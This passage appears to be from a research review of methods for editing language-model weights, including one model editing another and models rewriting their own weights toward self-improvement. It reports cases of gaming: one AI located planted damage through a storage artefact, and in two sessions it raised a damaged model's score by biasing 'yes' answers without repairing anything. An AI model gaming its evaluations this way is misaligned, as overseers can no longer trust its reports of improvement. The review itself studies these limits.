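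A useful change to a model's weights can be very simple. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and others in which rank-1 adapters recovered 73 to 90 per cent of reasoning performance. A rank-1 adapter adds a matrix of the form xyᵀ to W, so it can only move the output along x by an amount that depends on the input. The edit W′ has this form too. Yet the full weight differences that Mukherjee and colleagues examined were almost full-rank. Ordinary training apparently makes complicated changes even when a much simpler one would recover most of the performance, so subtracting two models' weights may be a poor way to find which changes mattered. Ward and others had to train their adapters to find the simpler change.

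### Removing the weakest parts of a matrix

Some of the earliest evidence that deleting part of a model could improve it came from Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Sharma and colleagues kept the largest patterns and deleted the rest. Deleting pattern i is the same as applying the edit (I − a·uuᵀ)W with a = 1 and u = uᵢ, so their method makes many such edits at once. It chooses the directions by size, regardless of what they do.

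In GPT-J, the model in which Hase and colleagues had edited facts, reducing one layer in this way raised accuracy on factual questions from 13.3 to 24.1 per cent. Most of the gains were on facts that were rare in the training data. Before the change, the model had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When used alone, the small patterns produced either such words or a wrong answer of the right kind, so they had apparently been interfering with the correct answer.

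The method needs no training, but it requires testing the model with each combination of layer, matrix type and amount to delete. This search finds the best setting only for the questions used in those tests. Deleting patterns from early MLP layers harmed performance, and even the successful reductions made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The clearest gains were in recalling facts, while the proposal is mainly about reasoning.

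Deleting a model's weaker patterns may be riskier with newer models. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can store much of what it learns from reinforcement learning outside its main patterns, so deleting the weaker ones could remove some of its reasoning. Later edits, such as those of Sun and colleagues, choose a direction by its effect on the model instead of by its size.

### Running some layers twice

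A researcher can also give a model more computation per token by sending each hidden state through some of the layers a second time. Researchers call this looping, which is unrelated to the failure in which a model repeats itself. It is one of the few changes that don't require choosing a subject, since every token gets the extra computation. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) applied one recipe to the middle four layers of models from seven families, without training or case-by-case adjustment, and reports gains across 45 combinations of model and benchmark.

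The weights take up no more memory, but if a model has N layers and repeats m of them, the cost of each token rises by a factor of

c = (N + m) / N

Repeating 6 of 24 layers takes 25% more computation per token. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) argue in *There Is No Free Loop* that such a change should therefore beat two alternatives: the same model with the same additional training but no repetition, and the best use of the same computation without repetition, such as longer answers.

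After a short period of training, repeating layers raised the average score on GSM8K and MATH-500 for only the smallest of three models. The average went from 44.2 to 48.3 per cent for the model with 0.8 billion weights, from 82.7 to 82.3 for the one with 4 billion, and from 86.5 to 85.9 for the one with 9 billion. The larger models had room to improve. On harder tests in mathematics and science, the 9-billion-weight model scored 6 to 13 points above the 4-billion-weight model, but repeating layers changed the 4-billion-weight model's scores by less than a point. Trying to teach the 4-billion-weight model to use its second pass through the repeated layers, after it had learned to reason, cut its average from 60.3 to 51.0 per cent.

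Even the small model's gain came partly from finishing more of its answers. Without any repeated layers, a rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the token limit, so that the model always answers, raised its score from 44 to 54 per cent. When both versions used this rule and equal computation, the version with repeated layers still scored higher, at 57.3 per cent against 54.8. Sukthanker and Cameron also repeated layers in a model with 8 billion weights, without further training. Its score on GSM8K rose from 89.4 to 91.4 per cent, which could be chance, and its score on MATH-500 barely changed. A 14-billion-weight model that took about 1.3 times as long scored 3.6 points higher on MATH-500 than the version with repeated layers.

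### Training an add-on and leaving the model alone

In *INTACT*, Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) instead left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a separate network, an encoder with 107 million weights. The encoder takes the model's hidden states for a question and produces 16 lists of numbers. The software inserts these after the question as if they were extra tokens, and the model then writes its reasoning and answer as usual.

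The encoder builds the lists in four groups of four. After each group, the frozen model processes everything so far, and the encoder uses the model's new hidden states to make the next group. In the first stage of training, each group learns to have the same effect on the model as a written step of reasoning. A second requirement keeps the model's writing close to what it would normally produce. Without this requirement, the GSM8K score of one 3-billion-weight model fell from 77.6 to 42.9 per cent. The second stage rewards the encoder when the model's final answer is correct.

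A single encoder, trained on mathematics, science and code, improved Llama-3.2-3B on all twelve benchmarks that Tire and colleagues tried. These included common-sense questions, which were absent from the training data. As a control, they also trained 16 lists that were the same for every question:

| Average score (%) | Frozen model | Same 16 lists for every question | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
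| Mathematics | 68.8 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| Science | 57.4 | 64.6 | 73.6 |
| Common sense | 42.6 | 48.5 | 61.6 |

The fixed lists could teach the model general habits, such as how to format an answer and when to stop. These habits account for almost all of the gain in mathematics but less than a third of the gain in common sense, so most of the broader improvement depended on the question. Ordinary training of the whole model on the same data scored 2.5 points higher than the encoder in mathematics and 1.0 higher in science, but 6.2 lower in common sense.

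This is the best evidence here that one setting can help across domains, and it came from training a new part rather than finding an existing one. It also took fairly little time to run. With an encoder trained only on mathematics, the average time per GSM8K problem fell from 4.2 to 3.4 seconds because the answers became shorter.

Some of the gains are smaller than they look. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.3 per cent on GSM8K alone and 83.6 per cent with an encoder, but the frozen model often kept writing after it had answered. Giving it the prompt format it was trained on raised its score to 78.4 per cent. The lists also have to match the question. When the model received lists made for a different question, its score dropped to 70.9 per cent, slightly below its original score. Each encoder works only with the model whose hidden states it learned from, so an AI that later edited its own weights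 might have to retrain the encoder.

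## Experiments in which one AI edits another model's weights

In the experiments so far, people decided what to change in a model. The proposal requires an AI that can make that decision. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) gave the job to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. They announced their results in a blog post on 2 November. In weight-space programming, a language model reads a network's weights, reasons about what they compute, and writes or changes them itself, without gradients. Their best-known result is an edit that raised a small model's score on competition mathematics from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

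### What Astra had to work with

The post covers eight experiments, and Astra had much more help in some than in others. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, lists the differences:

| What Astra had | Task | Weights in the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, no tools | Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | 4 of 4 correct |
| Weights as text, no tools | Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | 3 of 3 correct |
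| Weights as text and a record of one failure | Fix a network that drives a car | 172,000 | Success rate rose from 0 to 100% |
| A game's rules and code, no tools | Write a network that plays the game | 20,000 | Beat the best trained network in one of three games |
| Python | Name the language a text model learned | 7.2 million | 3 of 3 correct |
| Python | Tell which model flatters its users | 270 million | Failed |
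| Python and up to 50 runs of the network | Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Beat small trained networks |
| Python and 50 runs | Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | 7.9 to 48.1% |
| Python and 50 runs | Improve Gemma 3 270M at mathematics | 270 million | No clear gain |

Honnibal, who co-founded a language-software company, calls the post misleading because its summary treats the two kinds of experiment as one. Astra used different techniques to write a small network from scratch and to improve a large one. A single technique that could do both would suggest a deep understanding of weights. The criticism of the summary is fair, but the details were public. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing every prompt, every reply and all the code, and mentions an audit of all 1,125 model turns that confirmed which tools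 Astra had.

The no-tools results are real but narrow. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated several of them at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra named the right game every time, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights. But the prompt labeled the network's inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects", and the first layer's weights correspond directly to squares on the board. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to draw a heatmap of that layer, which shows the Breakout paddle as a line along the bottom row. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could tell where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did.

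Smaller models can do some of this too. Qwen 3.8 27B got the right answer for three of the games, after roughly an hour of computing for each (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*). In 132 attempts reported by Goworek and colleagues, the same model got the right answer 38 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the weights were shuffled.

Astra wrote a network from scratch that scored 517 points at Breakout. A network of the same design that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps scored 25, though other researchers have trained networks to score about 680. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network are not zero. Goworek and colleagues had two AI models translate the network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as it did in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra evidently worked out a strategy first, to calculate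 where the ball would land and move the paddle there, and then wrote weights that carry it out.

Writing a network this way works less well when nobody can state the strategy it should follow. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 50 per cent of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82 per cent, and an ordinary trained network gets 97. General reasoning is more like recognising digits than playing Breakout, because nobody can state the strategy for it, so an AI probably couldn't write itself a better reasoning part this way. Written networks may also be hard to train further. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a single ordinary training update removed most of a written network's success.

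The car experiment is closer to the proposal because Astra changed an already trained network. The car had to back up before jumping over a strip, and it failed in all 256 attempts before the edit. In one reply, Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. Maier notes that this was one edit on one task.

### The edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B

For the mathematics experiment, Astra could load the model's weights in Python and run the model on 50 batches of practice problems or texts. Takehi and colleagues call each batch a forward pass, although writing the answers takes thousands of passes through the network. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible issue but not how to fix it, so Astra did not have to diagnose the problem entirely by itself.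 *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the experiments with Anthropic's Claude, using a prompt that starts with "Make this model better at math by editing its weights".

Astra first looked at the model's answers. Of the first 96, 85 ran to the token limit, and many were repetitive. It then wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of useful reasoning and a version of it that looped. It used the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of text at one layer as a direction for looping.

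Next it looked for places that wrote this direction into the hidden states, and settled on the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19. The output matrix of each block has 3,584 columns, one for each neuron, and a column is what the block adds to the hidden state when its neuron is active. Astra changed how much each column pushed towards looping, using the kind of weight edit described earlier with different strengths a. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, lists the main trials from the logs:

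| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Every column, a = 1 | 33 |
| Every column, a = 2 | 43 |
| Every column, a = 3 | 48 |
| A random direction | 12.5 |
| The 64 columns per layer that wrote most of the looping direction, a = 6 | 55 |

Astra kept the last edit, which changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. Because a is above 1, the chosen columns now push the model away from looping.

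*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. Astra's edit came from both. The random direction barely helped, so the diagnosis mattered, but Astra found the strength and the number of columns by trial and error. By Barry's count, finding the direction took 15 minutes, while choosing the columns and strength took about 8 hours and 28 of the 50 batches. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, puts the whole run at 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage.

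Astra also made one attempt with a budget of 10 batches and one with 25. On problems it had not practised on, the results were:

| Batches allowed | MATH-500 (%) | IFEval (%) | MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 49.0 | 87.2 |
| 25 | 14.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 |
| 50 | 48.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as a required format. With 50 batches, the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, also rose, from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent. The attempts with 10 and 25 batches improved mathematics little, and the one with 25 did worse on IFEval than the one with 10. Each budget was tried only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

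The gain in instruction following isn't clear evidence of a general improvement, even though Astra had only practised on mathematics, because the model had looped on instruction-following tasks too. At least 28 per cent of the MATH-500 answers that the edited model finished were still wrong. Takehi and colleagues say in the post that fixing loops isn't the same as making a model better at mathematics, because the model can now finish answers it could already work out.

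They tested this by giving Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Only 8.5 per cent of its answers reached the token limit. Astra's edits raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent, and Astra itself described the gain as not established. This fits the explanation that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle and added no ability. But Gemma is only one model, with a third as many weights as the Qwen model, and it may have had little mathematical ability to bring out.

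### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Maier mainly objects that Takehi and colleagues didn't compare the Qwen edit with easier ways to stop loops, such as changing the settings or removing a direction found with standard tools. Others soon made both comparisons.

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes long reasoning before it answers, but the mode is off by default. According to the documentation, this model is prone to loops when thinking is on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that a user ran the unedited model with thinking off and the same token limit of 32,768. It scored between 44.0 and 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, depending on how one counts the answers, so turning thinking off did about as much as the edit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the score was 30.0 per cent.

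A replication by Jonathan Coletti, which Novaknown also describes, tested both versions of the model both ways:

| MATH-500 score (%) | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4 | 45.8 |
| Edited | 50.2 | 43.6 |

With thinking off, there was little looping to fix, and the edit lowered the score by 2.2 points (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 4.3). The edited model with thinking on has the highest score in the table, but its lead is smaller than the variation in the unedited model's scores in the other test.

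Takehi and colleagues reply that they chose "a reasonable setting where the model loops", and that turning thinking off doesn't fix the weights. That is true, and it is a good response to doubts about whether an AI can trace a fault to particular weights and correct it, but it doesn't support the claim that the model became six times better at mathematics. Takehi and colleagues also ran thinking mode with a lower temperature and token limit than the documentation recommends for competition mathematics. Goworek and colleagues cite a further test in which the gain shrank sharply under other settings.

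Barry supplied the other missing comparison by replacing most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints. The change to each output matrix has the form

ΔW = uvᵀ

where u is the looping direction and v has one number for each column. If h is the list of neuron values at some token, the edit adds (v · h)u to the hidden state. A good v should push looping tokens away from u and leave ordinary ones almost alone:

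v · h ≤ −δ for looping tokens

|v · h| ≤ ε for ordinary tokens

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance. No v satisfies every constraint, so the program minimizes Σ|vⱼ| plus a penalty for each violation. This tends to set most entries of v to zero, so the solution determines which columns to use as well as their strengths. Barry kept the eight most important columns in each layer and solved again. Each solution took about a minute.

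| Version of the model | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, Barry's direction | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

The linear program fixed the fault while changing only an eighth as many weights. For the last row, Barry used a simple repetition detector, instead of Astra's texts, to label tokens in the model's own answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. Both versions still used the layers Astra had picked. Gradients can also fix the same fault. Syed's trained edits, described in the previous section, cost about $49 in rented computing across all the experiments.

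Wang and colleagues argue that Astra was steering, with a push whose size varies from token to token, rather than editing weights "natively". They replaced Astra's rule for the size of the push with a trained one and got a further improvement. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the more obvious choice, the model's real answers, and Barry's mathematics scores suggest the same. This may be because each of Astra's pairs differed in little besides the repetition, while real looping answers differ from real successful ones in many ways.

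Goedecke objects that a competent human researcher would have done the same. People already use a tool called Heretic to find the direction for refusing requests and remove it from a model's weights, and Goedecke would have tried much the same thing on the loops. This counts against the post's claim that models read and write weights far better than we would expect humans to. It matters much less for the proposal, because an AI that did only what a good researcher does could still improve itself, and it could work on many copies at once. A bigger problem is that the fault was so easy to recognise. Anyone who reads a looping answer can see what is wrong and write an example of the same reasoning without the fault. It's much harder to write a pair of examples like this for whatever makes a model choose a poor approach to a proof.

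### Which kinds of edit succeed

*IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten configurations of AI models could make ten kinds of change to Gemma 3 4B. The editing models could read and write weights, run Gemma on a few prompts and inspect its predictions, but they had no Python or gradients. After an editor submitted its change, the benchmark tested the edited model on new questions and checked whether it still answered other questions correctly.

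If b is the share of target questions the original model gets right and e is the edited model's share, the score is

score = max(0, (e − b) / (1 − b)) × r

where r is the share of previously correct control answers that stay correct. An edit that raises success from 20 to 60 per cent achieves half of the possible gain. If 90 per cent of the control answers survive, it scores 0.45.

GPT-6.1 Sol at its medium reasoning setting did best overall. Its scores, those of Astra and those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol were:

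| Type of edit | GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a word a new meaning | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Use new labels for categories | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Avoid certain words | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Prefer British or American terms | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Answer in another language by default | 0 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Answer in a structured data format by default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep answers to a set length | 0 | 0 | 0 |
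| Update one fact | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Withhold one fact | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Resist false suggestions | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Each score comes from only three tasks with one attempt at each, so small differences mean little, but the broad pattern is clearer. The editors did well when the change concerned particular words, as when they made "saffron" mean a cube, and usually failed when it affected the form of a whole answer. No editor succeeded with the structured format, and only GPT-5.6 Terra improved at all on length, from two correct answers out of nine to three. Sun and colleagues did control the length of a model's reasoning, but they could average its hidden states over a thousand solved problems, which the editors in IWIBench had no way to do.

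None of the ten tasks involves improving a model's reasoning. The closest is resisting false suggestions, in which the model should keep its correct sum when a user confidently proposes a wrong one. The best score on that task was about 0.5. Success at one type of edit was also a poor predictor of success at others.

The edits did little damage elsewhere. Astra's left 99 per cent of the control answers correct, and GPT-6.1 Sol's left 97 per cent. *WeightBench* (2026), another benchmark, however, concludes that models can write small control networks but still can't patch language models precisely enough to avoid serious side effects.

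### Repairing damage with a known answer

When a model reasons badly, nobody knows what its weights ought to be, so it's hard to tell whether an edit has corrected the cause. Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, avoided this problem by deliberately damaging two small vision-language models that answered questions about where objects were in images. Aluguvelly rescaled a quarter of the rows in a matrix that connects the vision part to the language part, added noise to some weights in the vision part, and reversed the signs of some weights in the language part. Astra, the AI making the edits, received the damaged model, sixteen examples with answers, and a limited number of test scores for its attempts, but wasn't told where the damage was.

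Astra's repairs at first appeared to work. One model's accuracy had fallen from 83.3 to 38.5 per cent, and Astra raised it to 83.9. The other's had fallen from 75.0 to 55.5 per cent, and Astra raised it to 72.5. In 13 of 14 sessions, Astra restored every rescaled weight to its exact original value.

Astra was relying on a trace of how Aluguvelly had damaged the weights. The original weights had 16-bit precision but were stored in a 32-bit file, so their last 16 bits were all zero. Rescaling and noise filled in those bits, much as multiplying a $20 price by 1.37 adds cents. Astra used the filled-in bits to find the damage and work out the scaling factors.

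Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. This removed the trace but left the damage in place, since both models gave the same answers as before to every test question. On the first model, the AI made no edit in five of six sessions, and average accuracy rose only from 38.5 to 38.8 per cent. On the second, whose rescaling was more extreme, the AI still found the rescaled rows in four of six sessions but never found the noise. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points, compared with 17.5 for unrounded versions of the same damage. When Aluguvelly marked the damaged weights again in their last bits, the AI was again able to make repairs. Marking healthy weights instead produced no improvement.

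The rounded weights still held some evidence of the rescaling, because rescaling a row and rounding it leaves gaps in its values. For example, multiplying whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding never gives 2, 5 or 9. Astra didn't use such gaps on the first model until a sentence in the prompt suggested this kind of statistic. That hint raised the score by 19 points more than an irrelevant sentence did, but Aluguvelly could write it only because the fault was known. An ordinary weakness in reasoning doesn't mark the weights this way, and there may be no earlier, correct version to restore.

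Two sessions on the second model raised its score without repairing anything. The correct answer was yes for half of its test questions and no for the other half, and the damaged model nearly always answered no. In one session Astra reported no defect and made the numbers that represent "yes" 7.5 per cent larger, which raised the number of correct answers out of 96 by twelve. In another it made them 15 per cent larger. Before that edit, the model had answered no to 94 of the 96 questions. Afterwards it answered yes to 62 and scored 8.3 points higher, although its processing of the images was as damaged as before. An AI that judged changes to itself only by its score would have kept both edits.

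Gradient training recovered more accuracy from the rounded weights than Astra did with the hint. It changed nearly every weight it could and restored almost none to its original value. That is a drawback if the aim is to find the fault, but it matters little if the aim is only to improve an AI's performance.

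## Experiments in which a model edits its own weights

GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than the models it edited. An AI that edits itself doesn't have this advantage, and its weaknesses may also hamper its search for them. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested self-editing in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, using four Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B, 4B, 9B and 27B). They gave each model access to its own weights and asked it to become better at competition mathematics without any training, a process they call self-rewriting. In its best session, the 27B model raised its score on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

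Earlier systems changed their own weights less directly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes "self-edits", which are training data and instructions for training. Gradients then change the weights. The model chooses what to study but, unlike a self-rewriting model, does not choose which weights to change or what to change them to.

### How a session works

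The model edits a copy of its weights. The version that reasons and writes the code does not change during the session, so a bad edit can't damage it.

The session starts with a diagnosis. The model answers 256 practice problems and receives the graded answers, along with the share that ran out of tokens. It then works in turns, and in each turn it can do one of three things:

- run Python code that reads or replaces weights
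- answer practice problems with the unedited weights, the edited weights or both
- record the hidden states that its weights produce on texts it chooses

The model has 200 code runs and 20 forward passes. As in the Astra experiments, each "forward pass" is a batch, here of up to 512 answers. The software blocks any code that computes gradients or runs a training procedure. It also blocks edits to the output layer and edits that multiply a whole matrix by one number, which would act like a change of temperature.

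The instructions give the model a lot of help. They tell it to look at its unfinished answers first, find the components behind the failure and test changes at several strengths. They also provide a function for the edit W′ = (I − a·uuᵀ)W. The model still has to choose the texts to compare, the layers, the direction and the strength.

To judge an edit, the model can run a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Suppose there are m problems with n answers each. Let g be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, with a superscript 1 for the edited version and 0 for the unedited one. The change on problem i is

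d_i = (1/n) Σ_j (g¹_ij − g⁰_ij)

The estimated gain δ is the average of d_i over all the problems, and its standard error is

SE = √( Σ_i (d_i − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

For example, suppose each version answers four problems twice. The edited version gets one more answer right on each of two problems and does the same on the other two. The values of d are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the gain is 25 points. The standard error is 14 points, so a gain this large could easily be chance.

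Pairing removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems, but some randomness remains because the software isn't exactly reproducible. The same weights with the same seed can produce different answers.

### The first edit that helped

In its first session, the 27B model was limited to 16,384 tokens per answer. It got 61.7 per cent of the diagnostic problems right and ran out of tokens on 35.2 per cent, so nearly all the answers it finished were correct. In one unfinished answer, it found the result but then repeated the same four sentences until it reached the limit. The model recorded its hidden states on this answer and found that almost the same state recurred every 32 tokens.

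The model took the difference between the hidden states of an answer that had not finished and those of one that had, and removed half of that direction from ten matrices in five layers. The edit helped on ten problems, chosen by the model, where its answers had looped, but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty. The model decided to withdraw the edit. Tests with such long answers are slow, and the model had used only 7 of its 20 forward passes when its time ran out.

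Fan and colleagues then ran a second session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which made each test much quicker. This time 80.5 per cent of the diagnostic answers ran out of tokens. None of those had got stuck in a loop, and 96 per cent of the finished answers were correct. The model concluded that "my reasoning is sound" but too long-winded.

The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and edited the layers where they differed most, first layer 56 of 64 and then layer 48. These edits mostly did harm. In one test, the edit corrected one answer and spoiled six. After several failures, the model tried layer 8, where the difference was much smaller, in case the behaviour started earlier. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that the layers with the strongest measurements were not the best ones for editing facts.

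For its final edit, the model set u to the difference between the average layer-8 hidden states of 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones. It then edited the layer's two output matrices with a set to 0.05. In paired tests on 20, 30 and 39 problems, each set containing the previous one, accuracy rose by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points. When each of the 39 problems is counted once, accuracy rose from 22.4 to 29.6 per cent.

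The gain on new problems was much smaller. Both versions answered 490 held-out problems eight times each with the longer limit, and accuracy was 57.2 per cent without the edit and 58.3 per cent with it. Of the 3,920 pairs of answers, 289 were right only with the edit and 247 only without it. An edit with no effect would produce a gain at least this large about 4 per cent of the time.

The drop from 7 points to 1 probably has two causes. The model had chosen the edit using the practice problems, so some of the gain on them was probably luck. With the longer limit, only about a third of the answers ran out of tokens, instead of four fifths, so there was also less to fix.

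The model described its edit as removing an "excessive reasoning" direction, but an edit of this kind shrinks the layer's output along u whether that output is positive or negative. It therefore pushes the model towards finishing only on tokens where the layer was pushing it away from finishing.

### Eight sessions with a final check

Fan and colleagues next changed the procedure to catch edits that only seem to work. They kept the 4,096-token limit and let the model test up to four edits side by side. They also reserved 300 practice problems that the model couldn't read. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit once on 256 of these problems, with two answers per problem, and showed the model the result. The model could then submit the edit or withdraw it.

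They report the first eight sessions. The last column gives the accuracy on the same 490 held-out problems with the longer limit, where the unedited model scored 57.2 per cent.

| Session | Edit | Gain in the check (points) | Decision | Accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | Submitted | 57.8 |
| 2 | a = 5 along a measured direction in layer 63 | 6.6 | Submitted | 61.3 |
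| 3 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 4 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Log decay rate raised by 0.5 in layer 62 | 0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Log decay rate lowered by 0.5 in 9 layers from 40 to 50 | 0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | Submitted | 63.8 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance. Their 95 per cent intervals are 2.3 to 5.7 points and 5.0 to 8.1 points, respectively. The gain in session 1 could easily be due to chance.

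The model withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions, which is encouraging because an AI that kept every edit it tried would soon ruin itself. But the check couldn't distinguish a good edit from a nearly useless one. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both raised the score on the check by 2.5 points, but they raised the score on new problems by 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively. The check had a standard error of 1.2 points and used a quarter of the final token limit, so it could do little more than reject edits that had no effect or did harm.

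In Fan and colleagues' experiment, each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last without the two being compared. The paper emphasises that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but three unrelated edits would show rising accuracy by chance one time in six, so this pattern is not evidence that the edits build on one another.

Two trial sessions preceded these eight and used an earlier version of the procedure. In one, the model took the task for a role-play and stopped at its first turn. In the other, it withdrew its edit. Fan and colleagues had not yet evaluated the sessions after the eighth when they published their results.

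### Whether the best edit isolated a component

The largest gain came from adding the same number to a setting in three quarters of the model's layers. These 48 layers use linear attention. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, a linear-attention layer keeps a running memory of fixed size, which fades a little at each new token. In this kind of layer, the share of the memory that survives each token is

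share kept = exp(−A · ln(1 + e^(x + b)))

where A is a learned rate, x depends on the token, and b is the time-step bias. When x + b is well below zero, the logarithm is close to e^(x + b). Adding 0.5 to b then multiplies the rate of fading by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A memory that used to keep 99 per cent of its contents at each token would keep 98.4 per cent. After 100 tokens it would hold 19 per cent of what it started with, compared with 37 per cent before the edit. When x + b is well above zero, the edit makes little difference.

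According to the model, faster fading makes its long reasoning less likely to get stuck. This is plausible because a layer that retains less of a repeated passage may make the model less likely to repeat it again.

The edit treats all 48 layers alike and doesn't separate reasoning from anything else they do, so it is hard to call this isolating a component. Still, a general limit on performance could be a property of the whole system instead of a part, as Jensen thought g was when he described it as something like the speed of all mental processes. If memories that fade too slowly limited the model's reasoning on every subject, raising the bias would be the kind of change sought, even though it has no particular location.

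The results suggest that the edits did something narrower. They helped the model finish more answers, but the finished answers were no more likely to be correct:

| Version of the 27B model | Finished within 16,384 tokens (%) | Correct (%) | Correct among finished answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.4 | 57.2 | 86.1 |
| Session 2 edit | 71.2 | 61.3 | 86.1 |
| Session 8 edit | 73.9 | 63.8 | 86.3 |

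The simplest reading is that the 27B model, like Qwen3.5-0.8B before it, mainly started finishing answers it could already work out. This is still useful, because the model gets more problems right with the same number of tokens. If the extra finished answers were mostly to harder problems, however, staying at 86 per cent would be a small improvement in reasoning.

Most of the unedited 27B model's lost answers were still making some kind of progress at the limit. These made up 28 per cent of all its answers, and another 5.6 per cent ended in repetition. The session 2 edit cut the first group to about 16 per cent but more than doubled the second, to 12.6 per cent, and the overall score showed only the net gain.

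The session 2 edit may also simply make the token that ends the reasoning more likely. It changes the last layer, where setting a to 5 multiplies the output along u by −4. No later layer processes the result, so the edit acts almost directly on the scores for the next token. The instructions had ruled out stopping early regardless of the problem. Comparing the probability of the token that ends the reasoning before and after the edit could test this explanation.

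The three edits that significantly improved accuracy were in layer 8, in layer 63 and in all the linear-attention layers. If a single part were responsible for the unfinished answers, we would expect repeated searches to find it each time. The edit to all the linear-attention layers raised their time-step bias. Session 1 raised it six times as much, but in only 7 layers, and gained almost nothing. A small increase across many layers seems to have worked better than a large increase in a few.

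Several comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. Unlike Takehi and colleagues, Fan and colleagues didn't test a random direction or other random changes of the same size. They also didn't compare the session 8 edit with a short program that tries a few values of the same bias. Such a program might find the edit quickly, since one number determines the whole edit.

They also never allowed more than 16,384 tokens per answer. With a higher limit, many of the long answers would probably finish without an edit, and the gain might shrink. Another easy alternative to editing is Sukthanker and Cameron's rule of ending the reasoning shortly before the limit. The edits of the healthy model were tested only on mathematics. They might help with law or programming if the model also runs out of tokens there, but nobody has checked. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiments yet.

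### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model and asked the model to repair it. They replaced eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random noise. With noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread of the matrix's weights, the copy did about as well as the original on easy problems, so they used 200 times, which brought its score to zero.

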